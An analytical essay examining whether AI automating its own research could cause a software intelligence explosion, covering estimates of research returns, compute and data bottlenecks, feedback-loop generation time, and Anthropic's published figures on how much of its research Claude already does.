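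This calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems, and that the company will use all of its running capacity for research, leaving nothing for customers. The assumption about cost is more doubtful. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that the first systems to match experts might need to think for thousands of seconds to produce one second's worth of expert thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, roughly as many as the companies already have.

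This high cost might not last long. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that fall comes from better hardware. If software alone achieved the slowest of these rates, the workforce would grow 100-fold in a little over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

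A huge workforce makes research faster even if r is below 1. The value of r determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down as the easiest improvements run out.

### Estimating r by counting papers

If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

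Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025. Ho and Whitfill took existing estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision (programs that interpret images), reinforcement learning and language models, and used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. (Chan and colleagues describe the stand-in as the number of authors.) The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

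The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. For the other two fields, the intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, these figures make an acceleration after full automation more likely than not, but far from established. The intervals also don't account for any error in the equation itself.

Papers are a poor measure of research effort. A great deal of work inside companies never becomes a paper, and a count of papers about language would miss relevant work in other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer of the network, and the idea owes a lot to work on computer vision. The true r is higher than the estimate if the uncounted research grew more slowly than the counted research, and lower if it grew faster.

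Ho and Whitfill's measure of progress is also a problem, because it assumes that software improved at a constant rate, although several measures of AI capability began rising faster in 2024. If software contributed much to that change, using a single average rate could make the estimated returns too high or too low, depending on what happened to research effort at the same time.

### Forethought's case for a high r

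Forethought makes the fullest argument that r is high enough for an explosion. Eth and Davidson begin with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, then four, and so on. Everything depends on how many papers each further doubling needs:

| | Fizzle | Steady growth | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
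| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months each doubling takes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. In the last column, each doubling of efficiency needs 50% more papers than the one before, but the workforce also doubles each time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If this continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

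Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. r equals λ/β when λ is 1, that is, when researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

Eth and Davidson then collect estimates from several fields. Epoch AI's earlier central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson compare a median improvement of 28% a year on large problems with growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 4, a result they advise treating with great caution.

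These figures mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts or software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson think that including these might double r, and that accounting for new capabilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4. They cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would stay fixed in a software-driven explosion, whereas past researchers had more computing power every year.

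The measurements in this argument are fairly consistent with an r somewhat above 1, but the adjustments are judgements, and they are much larger than that margin. Someone who accepted the cut for fixed hardware but not the two doublings would probably end up below 1. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it, which seems a bit too confident given a range for r of 0.5 to 2.

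Eth and Davidson argue that even if r is too low for progress to accelerate, software could improve a lot before progress slows substantially. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson guess that this is about as much as the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from hardware and spending. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Safety researchers would be short of time in both cases, but far more so in the second.

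### Efficiency is not intelligence

The equation describes how much AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, whereas Good's argument was about machines that get smarter. A data centre full of copies of GPT-2 would not discover much, however efficiently they ran.

Chan and colleagues consider two extreme cases. If every improvement reduces the compute needed to run models, effort grows in proportion to A, because the same chips can run more copies. If every improvement makes training more efficient, developers can train a more capable model with the same compute, but they can't run more copies. Effort is then proportional to A only if the gain in ability has the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. They call this assumption potentially questionable. The existing estimates of r use training efficiency, so they measure the second case, which depends on this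 assumption.

The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of A makes the next improvement about twice as hard. For progress to accelerate, each doubling must also raise effective effort by more than about 65%, since 1.65^1.40 is about 2. Progress would still accelerate if a doubling of efficiency were worth 80% more researchers, but not if it were worth 50% more.

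It's hard to say whether returns are increasing or diminishing. The question came up in the comments on *rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 post about a reply to sceptics by Davidson and a co-author. A commenter objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies have the same ideas and the same blind spots. Davidson's co-author asked the commenter to imagine that a leading laboratory could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher there. The copies would start out identical, but they could retrain and work on different problems, whereas hiring the same number of real people would mean taking progressively less able candidates. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

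Both views are probably right for some numbers of copies. A few hundred copies of Ava would be very useful to a laboratory. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires the ten-millionth copy to add nearly as much as the thousandth, and no laboratory has experience at that scale. Developers could help by training models to differ from each other, but nobody knows how much this would help.

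The true returns could also be higher than the estimates if the equation gives too little weight to capability. Chan and colleagues point out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, a modest gain in capability could matter more than a large increase in the number of researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models progress in AI efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency supplies more AI labour, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. In the long run, whichever is weaker limits how fast research capacity grows, so an intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 from both. On this model, a company with a billion AI researchers could still see progress slow down because they all depended on the same few people for the tasks AI couldn't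 do.

### Old data and a stretched model

Estimates of r use data from years when computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of compute but fairly small gains when they use little. Estimates of r count this progress as the result of research, though growth in computing power may have caused some of it. Forethought also worries that researchers may have been picking the easiest ideas at each new scale. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at a scale where they had already found the easiest ideas.

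Both effects make the estimates of r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The size of the error depends on how much compute researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's rough correction for this would push all their estimates below 1.

Another weakness is that economists built the equation to describe whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to AI means assuming that λ stays the same when the workforce grows a thousandfold in a few years. The equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with infinitely many researchers it gives infinite progress in five minutes. But some experiments can't start until others have finished, so λ would almost certainly fall at some point, and r would fall with it.

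Even without that problem, r can't stay above 1 forever, because there must be some limit to what a given chip can do. Forethought sees no reason to expect that limit to be just above the level of human researchers. Developers will probably train the first fully automated researchers with far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that learning can be much more efficient than it is now. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it tells us little about how long r would stay high.

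### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that nobody has justified the growth an intelligence explosion requires. His target is the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that machines might approach human intelligence, and that general intelligence is a coherent idea, so that he can concentrate on the growth. He gives five reasons for doubt:

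- Sustained growth at an accelerating rate is an extraordinary claim, and it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
- Growth runs into physical limits. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom.
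- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

He then examines two well-known arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one example from the very beginning of a field can't show that returns stay high, because easy discoveries are still available then. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.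 Both replies seem right, and together they greatly weaken Chalmers's argument.

The other argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom sets the speed of improvement equal to design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. To get an explosion, he supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He assumes that the effort behind those doublings was roughly constant, but Thorstad points out that it grew. By one leading estimate, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research.

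Bostrom's assumption amounts to setting β to zero in the equation, so that each proportional improvement is as easy as the last. Thorstad is right to reject that, but in the newer argument β is about 1, and an explosion can still happen if λ is larger. Thorstad himself notes that many defenders of the idea of an explosion now build diminishing research productivity into their models. A sceptic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, not just that they get harder to find.

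Moore's law shows that research productivity can fall dramatically even when r, the number of times output doubles for each doubling of research effort, is far above 1. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings, so r was roughly 5. Forethought gives similar figures for hardware, about 7 for computing in general and about 5 for the chips used in AI, but warns that they may be too high. The semiconductor figure doesn't show that r is high for software, and it counts spending on equipment as well as on people, which makes it higher than a figure for labour alone.

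Thorstad's point that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power is better supported. He cites a survey which found that the pattern Yudkowsky noted in chess, linear gains from exponentially more computing power, also holds in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. One reply is that the feedback loop needs more research to get done, which doesn't require each researcher to be smarter. That reply depends on the assumption that ten million copies are equivalent to roughly ten million researchers, so the disagreement comes back to Ava.

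In *rebooting the singularity*, Davidson and his co-author also reply by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. Forethought's case with r at 0.7 shows how that could be true. In that case, software improves 30-fold in under a year and then slows down. This is very different from the growth Thorstad argues against, but it would still leave regulators very little time.

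A reader of the post noticed that the draft gave r for linear programming as 1.51, while the median in the cited source was 1.08. Davidson's co-author explained that he had meant to use a simpler estimate from the same source, because he trusted it more. If the choice between two methods can change r this much in a long-established field, the second digit in estimates for language models probably means very little.

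Thorstad's best example is world population, which grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The modellers had good data and a curve that fitted, but they wrongly assumed that the growth would continue. The calculation by Chan and colleagues could go wrong in the same way. For the pace to rise tenfold, r has to stay near 1.39 while efficiency improves about 370-fold. If r dropped to 1 after a 20-fold improvement, the pace would level off at about three times today's.

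## Whether compute, data and time limit a feedback loop

In the calculation of a tenfold pace in 17 months, the number of AI researchers can grow without limit while the stock of chips stays fixed. Those researchers would need chips for their experiments, data to train the next model on, and time for the training to finish. If any of these ran short, more researchers might add very little to the pace.

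### Bakers and ovens

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one is of little use without more of the other. Bakers and ovens are an example, since a bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by hiring ten more bakers. Butter and oil are closer to substitutes, since a cook with plenty of one can mostly do without the other. People who doubt a software-driven explosion think that researchers and compute are complements, because finding out whether an idea works takes experiments, and experiments need chips.

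The standard way to put numbers on this is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. If compute K and research labour L have equal weight, and both equal 1 today, then

pace of software progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, and at 1 the formula is a plain average. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, and a fixed amount of one caps the pace, however much there is of the other. At zero the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, here the square root of K × L. The pace then has no cap, but with K fixed, a hundred times as many researchers raise it only tenfold.

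Suppose ρ is −0.2 and compute stays at 1. As L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero. With unlimited researchers only the compute term is left, and the pace is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. Lower values of ρ give much lower ceilings:

| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
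| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

A 32-fold speed-up might not last, because ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency made the next one twice as hard, progress would be back at today's pace after five doublings.

### Borrowing a number from manufacturing

Economists have estimated ρ for labour and capital in many industries. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had used a figure from American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software-driven explosion would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

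Davidson gives several reasons not to apply such figures to AI. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research would also become smarter and think faster. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero, possibly because firms need years to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

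He also estimates ρ from the maximum speed-up possible with fixed compute. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers would surely speed up progress more than tenfold, because they could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop failing ones early. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

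His case against borrowing the manufacturing figure is convincing, but his replacement range is much less secure because it depends on a guess about the ceiling, which is what is in dispute. He also thinks the choice between −0.2 and 0 matters little early in an explosion, when labour is between 10 and 1,000 times today's level. That holds at 10 times, but at 1,000 times the gap in the table is threefold.

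### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution between compute and staff in AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, pay, compute and chip rental prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when compute gets 1% cheaper relative to pay. Compute and staff are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

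Over the decade, chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. In the first version of their model, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6. If the price of compute halved relative to wages, a company would use six times as much compute per employee. On these figures, a fixed supply of compute would not put a ceiling on research output as labour grows.

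Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest current training runs, called frontier runs. The price of an experiment then depends on its size as well as the price of compute. If the price of compute falls to a fifth while frontier runs become a hundred times larger, each experiment costs twenty times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies kept paying for them instead of using more staff. This version gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

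The conclusion reverses depending on whether useful experiments must grow along with frontier training runs. With an elasticity below 1 and fixed compute, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers alone could then cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so only the size of the staff can vary. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio may be wrong even for OpenAI, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*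 (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis entitled "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments". The first estimate is doubtful too, because adding the size of training runs to the model completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version were correct.

### Whether experiments have to grow

Davidson had discussed this question a few months earlier. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments, which sceptics treat as fixed, would then grow along with the number of researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, however, the frontier model improves too, so an experiment at its scale needs as many chips as before and the gain cancels out.

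Davidson gives two reasons why a shortage of compute for large experiments might not limit software progress. First, researchers might learn what they need from ever smaller experiments. Second, frontier runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress did not slow down. This history is good evidence against a rigid limit. It is weaker evidence about a world with a fixed supply of chips, because small experiments became far more plentiful over the same period and may have made up for the missing large ones.

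Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research might improve the method. But in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes work by his team at the University of Chicago in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and confirm.

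Experiments could do much to settle this. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones. For example, a company could rank twenty ideas using a thousandth of its usual compute, then train them all at full size and see whether the ranking held. If it did, compute would limit the feedback loop much less than Whitfill and Wu's second version implies. However, a test at full size needs a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies could also publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, as Chan and colleagues want governments to require.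 These figures would at least replace the assumed ratio of one to three.

### The compute correction to *r*

Fixed compute can stop an acceleration even if there is no ceiling. The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, come from years in which compute and staff grew together. To see what happens when only the researchers multiply, Ho and Whitfill use a Cobb–Douglas function with unequal weights:

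research effort = K^(2/3) × L^(1/3)

The two thirds is their estimate of compute's share of research spending, which they guess is between 59 and 75%. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. With K fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. An explosion therefore requires (1 − 2/3) × r, a third of the original quantity, to exceed 1. This reduces their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

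A different measure of research effort uses OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model training tripled. These figures give an r slightly below 1 even before the correction, though they leave out what OpenAI learned from outside research.

The correction depends heavily on the compute share. If the share is two thirds, researchers with a tenth of their compute should work about 78% more slowly. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, asked AI researchers about this case, and they estimated a slowdown of about 40%. That estimate implies a share of about 0.22, which would lower Ho and Whitfill's range only to about 0.9 to 1.5. The estimate is a guess, though,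 and a researcher with a small compute budget can still learn from colleagues who have large ones.

Davidson and Houlden themselves make a smaller correction. They raise the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to 4, for the same reasons that Eth and Davidson gave. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and further adjustments bring it to 1.2. The cut from 4 to 3 is small because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and that rising compute has not increased the number of these. If so, researchers made their past progress without running more of these experiments, and keeping the number fixed would slow progress only a little. A threefold cut at that step would have left the final estimate well below 1.

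In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λs) times as long as the one before, where s is labour's share of research effort. The table uses the values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the 17-month example, and a first doubling of 100 days. It is arithmetic from the formula and not a published forecast:

| | Labour's share is 1 | Labour's share is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes | 0.76 times as long as the last | 1.46 times as long as the last |
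| First five doublings, in days | 100, 76, 58, 44, 34 | 100, 146, 212, 309, 451 |
| Time for a 32-fold improvement | About 10 months | About 3 years and 4 months |

Software progress could still be alarming if it started fast, even with each doubling taking longer than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that full automation would at first speed up software progress eightfold. They take the recent doubling time to be three months, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. If each later doubling took 1.46 times as long as the one before, five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take only four and a half months.

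Their own simulations, which allow for a wide range of starting speeds and returns, give about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. The model assumes that ρ is zero, so a hard compute ceiling would lower both chances.

### Data that a program can check

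Developers have trained language models mostly on internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that outperform them. Better use of existing data helps, but some of the gains are available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of removing duplicated text from scraped web pages.

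In mathematics and programming, developers work around the shortage of data with reinforcement learning, which uses a model's own attempts as training data. A program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the feedback arrives within seconds or minutes.

Much of AI research suits this method because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the model learns faster. In biology, a model can suggest a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but a laboratory has to test them. If a coding attempt takes one minute to check and a cell experiment takes three weeks, the coding model gets about 30,000 results, one after another, before the biology model gets one. Running many cell experiments at once helps, but later experiments often depend on the results of earlier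 ones.

*State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes the strongest case that data will hold back even AI research. It argues that progress depends on people exploring data and acting on hunches, whereas AI systems are getting better at improving narrow scores by trial and error. When the team behind the Tülu 3 model added a small set of artificial examples about following instructions, the model also got better at mathematics. The essay calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. It expects training in the physical world to be even slower, because robots wear out and their surroundings change, so a model would need constant retraining just to maintain its performance.

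The essay also claimed that measured abilities were improving steadily, not accelerating. Epoch AI's later comparison of growth curves contradicts this for mathematics and programming. But those are the fields where programs can check the answers, so the faster progress there fits the essay's view of data quite well.

A shortage of checkable data would probably make an intelligence explosion uneven across tasks. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that even unlimited computing efficiency might not help a system with tasks where nobody has a clear way to rate the results. AI could then become vastly more efficient and still be worse than people at some kinds of work. If choosing research directions were one of them, the feedback loop would slow down.

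Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that separate the contribution of data from that of better algorithms. In the simplest design, researchers would train four models, one for each combination of an old or new algorithm with an old or new dataset. If the new data accounted for most of the improvement, a software-driven explosion would look less likely. Another useful experiment would be to train a model only on tasks that a program can check, then have experts judge its work on tasks that no program can check. A large gain on the second kind of task would suggest that slow feedback is less of an obstacle than it seems.

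### One trip round the loop

Yudkowsky's reactor example showed why the length of each cycle matters, and Ord applies the same idea to AI. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". In each cycle, the current model helps design a better training method, the company uses that method to train a new model, and the new model takes over the research.

When r is above 1, the standard equation leads to a vertical asymptote, a date at which software efficiency becomes infinite. This happens partly because the equation treats feedback as continuous, with every improvement speeding up research immediately. Ord shows that if each trip around the feedback loop takes some time, growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if this generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If the first trip takes 12 months and each later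 trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into 24 months. If trip *n* takes 12/*n* months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generation time also shrinks towards zero, but the total time grows without limit.

Whether a system's ability reaches infinity by a fixed date depends more on how long each trip around the loop takes than on how much each trip adds. If the trips get shorter fast enough, adding one unit of ability each time is enough. If no trip can take less than a week, there are at most about 52 a year, so ability stays finite even if every trip squares it. Starting from 10, it would go to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, which is far faster than exponential growth.

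Ord also has an example that doesn't depend on separate trips:

dA/dt = A × log A

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. A's growth rate would keep rising, but A would be finite on every date. The same is true of a measure of AI ability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 310-fold, and it would still be finite on every later date, though many people would call its growth hyperbolic.

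These results make it hard to recognise an explosion from a short run of data. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole future course, so Ord treats a measured r above 1 as only limited evidence. Some measures can also reach infinity harmlessly. For example, a model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still learn slowly or lack creativity.

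A minimum time for each generation of AI to produce the next would prevent ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, which hardly anyone expects anyway, but it could also limit how fast AI improves. Ord thinks that growth might speed up as machines take over the research and generations get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off near some limit on ability. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year, which he considers dangerous enough.

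Training is probably the longest part of the loop at present. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence on how much this would slow an explosion. If every improvement required a new three-month run, there could be only four generations a year, but a fourfold gain from each would still improve software 256-fold in that year.

Developers could also shorten the wait by improving a finished model with further training, better prompts or new tools instead of starting again. Forethought adds that better algorithms have historically made training and experiments more efficient, so both could get faster over time. After a 16-fold gain in efficiency, for instance, a company could finish its next run in a quarter of the time and still train with four times the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model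 that uses part of each software gain to shorten training, and their broad conclusions held.

The shortest loops probably can't replace the longer ones. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from doing this to run out quickly unless the underlying model also changes. At the other extreme, replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

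Generation time is easier to measure than ρ or r, because it needs only dates. Ord suggests requiring companies to report it, with separate figures for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. A useful record would show when each model began to help with research and when its successor took over. If the intervals kept shrinking while each generation brought as large a gain as before, training time would not be much of a limit. If they levelled off at, say, six weeks, that would be evidence of a minimum generation time. Public release dates are a poor substitute, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before anyone outside sees it.

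## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Davidson and Houlden's guess of an eightfold jump in the pace of software progress applies to full automation, which no leading company claims to have reached. But during 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research their models already do. Most of the figures are large and have risen quickly. Hardly any of them measure how much faster AI research is going, although people often read them that way.

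### Four numbers for one project

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours. The researcher spends 40 hours writing code, 20 analysing results, 10 deciding what to try and 30 waiting for models to train. She then gets an AI system that writes 90% of the lines of code. She still has to direct and check it, so coding takes 10 hours instead of 40. The system also helps with the analysis, which now takes 10 hours, but the decisions and the training take as long as before.

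| Quantity | Value for this project | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | Time spent checking the code, and all the other work |
| Share of tasks done mostly by AI | One in three | How long each task used to take |
| Speed-up of the worker | 2.3 times (70 hours of work become 30) | Waiting for training |
| Speed-up of the project | 1.7 times (100 hours become 60) | Whether the results are as good |

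Nobody could calculate the last number from the first. Even the last number doesn't determine how much the laboratory gains, because the researcher could start a second project while she waits. She might finish 2.3 times as many projects as before if there are chips to spare, but hardly any more if the chips are already in use all day.

Takeoff models require an estimate of how many times faster the whole AI research process goes with AI help than without it. This is the hardest of these quantities to observe, because no company runs the same research without AI for comparison.

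### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster, which they call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *n* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/n)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, that part shrinks from 80% of the old time to 8%. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 28% of the old time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would be only five times faster.

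| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Most that any AI could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The share *p* has to be a share of the time the work took before AI helped, not a share of the code. If writing code took up 30% of the time in a research process, and AI wrote 80% of the code ten times faster than people did, AI would have sped up only 24% of the work, and the whole process would go about 1.3 times faster.

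The work that AI can't do also takes up a growing share of the remaining time. In the 80% example, it grows from a fifth of the job to over two thirds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes this happening at the company. Once its engineers were producing far more code, human review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic now has a Claude model check proposed changes as well. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the model would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. So a bottleneck can itself be partly automated, but people are still needed to catch the bugs that the model misses.

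Amdahl's law can underestimate the overall speedup because it assumes that people keep working in the same way. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers might run ten rough experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The law can also overestimate the speedup when steps overlap. Writing code faster saves no time if the researcher used to write it while waiting for a training run that still takes all night.

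### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic has published figures for three of the four quantities. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company counts lines that reached production and that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have publicly cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative, partly because some of the remaining lines are in automatically generated files that no person wrote.

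The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In September 2026 Anthropic added a figure for AI's share of the work, using an index based on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0 (AI plays no part) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 3, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured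 had reached level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic was using its own product to grade its own product, which doesn't make the grades wrong but is a good reason to have somebody else grade a sample of the tasks.

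The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was. A task counts as "led" only once it moves from level 3 to level 4. If Claude was improving steadily at hundreds of tasks and many of them were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a quarter of the work up to that level.

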